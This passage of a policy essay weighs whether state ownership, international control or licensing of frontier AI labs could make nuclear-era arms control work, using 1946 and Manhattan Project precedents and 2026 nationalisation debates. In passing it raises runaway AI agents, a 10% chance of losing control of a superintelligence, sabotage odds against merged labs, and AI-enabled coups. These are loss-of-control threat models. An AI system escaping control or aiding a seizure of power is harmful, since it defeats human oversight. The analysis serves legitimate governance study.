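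The Shenzhen meeting did produce one limit. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Elsewhere in the interview he confined this to "major" military actions, a much weaker promise. The limit goes beyond the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it governs how armies use AI and places no obligations on the companies that build it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

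The two governments' statements on the dialogue and the incident channel give companies no part in either, but the channel can't work without them. When the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, each government could expect to hear about an accident with its own missiles from its own officers. An American official who needs to warn China about a runaway agent may first have to hear about it from OpenAI, which took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after recording it. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but its definition of these incidents centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and probably would not have covered the Medicare breach. Until American law requires companies to report such breaches quickly to the federal government, China may have to wait as long as Australia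 did for a warning.

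## Would government ownership make the nuclear model fit?

If private ownership keeps nuclear-era theory from fitting AI, governments could change the ownership. A government that built frontier models itself would hear about a runaway agent from its own staff and could order the work stopped. The nuclear precedents are an international authority, a national crash project, and a government-owned laboratory run by a company under contract. The table shows how well each meets the five assumptions, along with licensing, under which the companies would keep ownership.

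| Nuclear-era assumption | International authority | National project | Government-owned, company-run laboratory | Licensed companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state owns and commands the weapon | No state does | Yes | Mostly, but it needs the company's staff | It can stop work but hardly direct it |
| One decision-maker can comply | Yes | Yes, if no private laboratory remains | Yes, for its own sites | Only through each company |
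| Weapons are countable and distinct | Partly, since any rival site is illegal | No | Slightly, if military work has its own sites | No |
| Owners hold weapons and do not sell them | No, it supplies users | Only if the state gives up sales | Only at its own sites | No |
| An attack on the weapon is an attack on the state | It is an attack on all the members | Yes | Yes | No |

### An international owner

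In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study how the world might control atomic energy. Its five consultants were David Lilienthal, head of the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority; the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer; and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) describes how the consultants began with inspection, as most people did, and unanimously gave up on it as the main safeguard.

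Nuclear power and nuclear bombs depended on many of the same plants, so inspectors would have to judge what an owner intended. A single uranium plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors, and few good scientists would want the job. The inspectors would have to check on people of every rank, and they could hardly search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

The consultants proposed ownership instead. Under their plan, known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a United Nations body called the Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and own every plant that could make bomb material. It would also research explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of a new danger. Countries and companies could still run research reactors, and eventually power stations, under licence and with fuel leased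 from the Authority. The consultants thought that "denaturing" this fuel would make it useless for bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this is not technically possible.

Ownership by the Authority would make cheating easier to detect. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that none would gain a great advantage if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. Once the plan was fully working, according to the report, no nation would legally own atomic weapons or the means to make them.

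Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN that June, made it stricter toward the Soviet Union and more favorable to business. He left mining and refining to private companies. This gave up part of the advantage, because a lawful mine could again hide unlawful work. He also wanted violators punished swiftly, with no Security Council veto to protect them. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its secrecy about its research and about its uranium, and that Washington was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to go ahead with the deal.

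Moscow proposed instead that every country destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, when only the United States had any. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and they doubt that better policymaking would have saved it. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb, many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, and Moscow would have seen any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington as a mortal threat. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that a rival will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

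Hatz also reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea of international control for emerging technologies in 2024. An authority that owned every large cluster of AI chips would make inspection easier, because any other large cluster would be illegal and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. But the consultants of 1946 were relying on the fact that a bomb needs uranium, and they wrote that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. AI is moving in that direction because training needs fewer chips each year, so the authority would have to keep taking over smaller and more ordinary data centres. If the authority collapsed, every host country could keep a copy of the authority's best model.

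### A national project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. According to MeriTalk, this was the first of its 32 recommendations. The commission wanted Congress to fund long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the project priority for supplies. It did not propose that the government own the result. In the original Manhattan Project, by contrast, General Groves's contract with DuPont gave the government every patent.

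Two years later, companies are still building the leading American models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins with a different proposal, to create a single agency to stop China evading export controls and sanctions. President Trump invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, but that programme uses AI to speed up research at the Energy Department's laboratories. In October 2026 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Appointing senior officials to lead an effort does not give the government ownership of an AI laboratory.

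A fully state-run project would put AI development under the president's direct command. The president could promise Beijing a limit and carry it out by giving an order, without having to persuade a supplier or risk losing a lawsuit. A rival would know whom to threaten, and an attack on the project would clearly be an attack on the United States. But the promise would be harder to verify, because a classified programme would hide most of what outsiders now learn from the companies.

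Government ownership would not change the technology either. The same model would still be useful to both banks and armies, and nobody could recall Kimi K3.1 Pro from the people who have downloaded it. Customers would still want to buy AI, and if the state kept its best models to itself, they would buy from foreign companies. To keep those customers, the state would have to run a commercial AI business. A government that took over Anthropic would also take over its enormous commitments to buy computing power, and would have to sell a great deal of AI or use tax money to pay for them.

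Winning the race to AGI might not settle the competition that worries the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Its *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models let Chinese factories use AI with less computing power, and that the data those factories collect can give China an advantage that controls on training chips would not prevent. A crash project to build one very capable model would not prevent that advantage either.

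### Would a state project provoke rivals more than companies do?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a crash project to build superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. For the sake of argument, they accept two premises of those who want to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this. If so, China and Russia would have to regard an American project as a threat to their survival, and might attack its data centres or chip factories before it was finished.

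They see only three ways to avoid that danger. Rivals might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or China might think it could win, in which case the race would be too close for either side to spend time on safety. Tighter security does not help much, because China keeps pace if its spies can get in and has more reason to attack if they cannot. Putting the work in one guarded place also makes it easier to destroy.

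Their strongest argument for racing is a hypothetical example. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US does not, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cared only about its survival would build. But if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%, not building would be safer, so the case for a crash project depends heavily on how likely China is to hold back.

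One objection is that companies already provoke rivals. To show why China and Russia might feel threatened, Katzke and Futerman quote an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of a private company, wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success as a sign of American power, and a rival that already sees companies this way would learn less from a formal takeover.

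Still, a state project would probably alarm a rival more than a private one would. A rival can hope that a company's next model will be mainly a product, but could no longer hope that if the Pentagon owned the company. State ownership would also let the government call off the work. That control matters more than the added alarm when the two governments are negotiating, but otherwise a state project mostly confirms the rival's fears.

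Merging the laboratories would also improve a saboteur's odds. In the earlier illustration with five laboratories, moving everything into one project would raise the chance of stopping the whole American effort from 35% to 81%. That would make the threat behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) more believable and an actual attack more tempting.

### Government plants, private operators

One possible compromise, used at American weapons laboratories, is for the state to own the site and the product while a company supplies the staff. When DuPont left Hanford in 1946, General Electric took over operations and the government kept ownership of the plant. The telephone company AT&T ran the Sandia weapons laboratory without profit from 1949 to 1993 while also operating an enormous commercial business.

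Under the same arrangement for AI, a company that disagreed with the Pentagon could leave but could not take the model weights with it. The government could change what the model refused to do, if it had people who knew how. It would still depend on the contractor's researchers to develop the next version, and they would be harder to replace than the operator of a finished reactor.

The larger difficulty is that an AI company could use nearly everything it learned on a government model to improve the one it sells, whereas AT&T could not use bomb parts in its telephones. If the government forbade this, the best companies might refuse the contract. If the government allowed it, the military technology would reach the market within months, and the government would control its own copy while similar models were sold elsewhere.

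Government ownership doesn't guarantee supervision either. In June 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant owned by the Energy Department, where the contractor Rockwell made plutonium cores for bombs. Rockwell later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes at the plant and paid $18.5 million.

### The fight over nationalisation in 2026

Support for public ownership in the United States crosses party lines. In early June, Trump said the government might take shares in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, while Anthropic did not take part. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocked Republicans for embracing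 what they had called socialism under President Biden.

Owning shares would give the government money but little control over the company, and it could make arms control harder because the government would share the company's financial reason to keep developing AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Treasury owned 10% of a company worth $1 trillion, and that a pause in development would cut the company's value by a fifth. Agreeing to the pause would cost the Treasury $20 billion.

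Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argues from the left for full nationalisation. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy billionaires, sees its control as a question of sovereignty, and would pay the owners nothing. He would use the Defense Production Act, which looks unworkable. Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, a year after the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without congressional authority. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes. Sanders has since backed a different approach, proposing with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

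On the other side, R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every technological revolution brings demands for central control or public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs, and that AI is only the latest example. Amodei, who as Anthropic's CEO has an obvious interest in companies keeping some control, takes a position in between. According to Bolt's *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (2026), he is uneasy about private companies building AI but would rather share control with the government than hand it over.

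The most serious objection is that government ownership could help officials seize power at home. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to overwhelm foreign armies would give whoever controlled it the same advantage over other Americans, which would make a coup much easier. This applies to a company too, but a government already has the army and the police. If the government had owned Claude, officials could have dropped the limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance without the public hearing of a dispute.

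### Owning or licensing

Under licensing, companies would keep their property but need permission before training or releasing the most capable models. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require permission for releases. Arms control mostly requires governments to stop things, so licensing could give governments most of the power they need for it. Companies could still challenge an abusive order in court.

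The consultants of 1946 would have warned that a licence's value depends on the agency that enforces it. They insisted that whoever controlled atomic energy had to know as much about it as the people who worked with it, so their plan gave the Authority its own laboratories. It also gave the Authority control of the fuel, so that it could refuse to supply a reactor it considered unsafe. An AI regulator would similarly need researchers and computers good enough to check what companies told it, and the power to cut off a violator's supply of chips. That would require a public laboratory, but it could be much smaller than one built for a crash project, and it would have no reason to try to win the AI race.

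A state that owned the leading AI laboratory would have trouble keeping promotion separate from regulation. The Atomic Energy Commission spent two decades both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety, until Congress decided in 1974 to give regulation to a separate agency. A president with a national AI project would face the same conflict, and could cite China's progress whenever the regulator asked for a delay.
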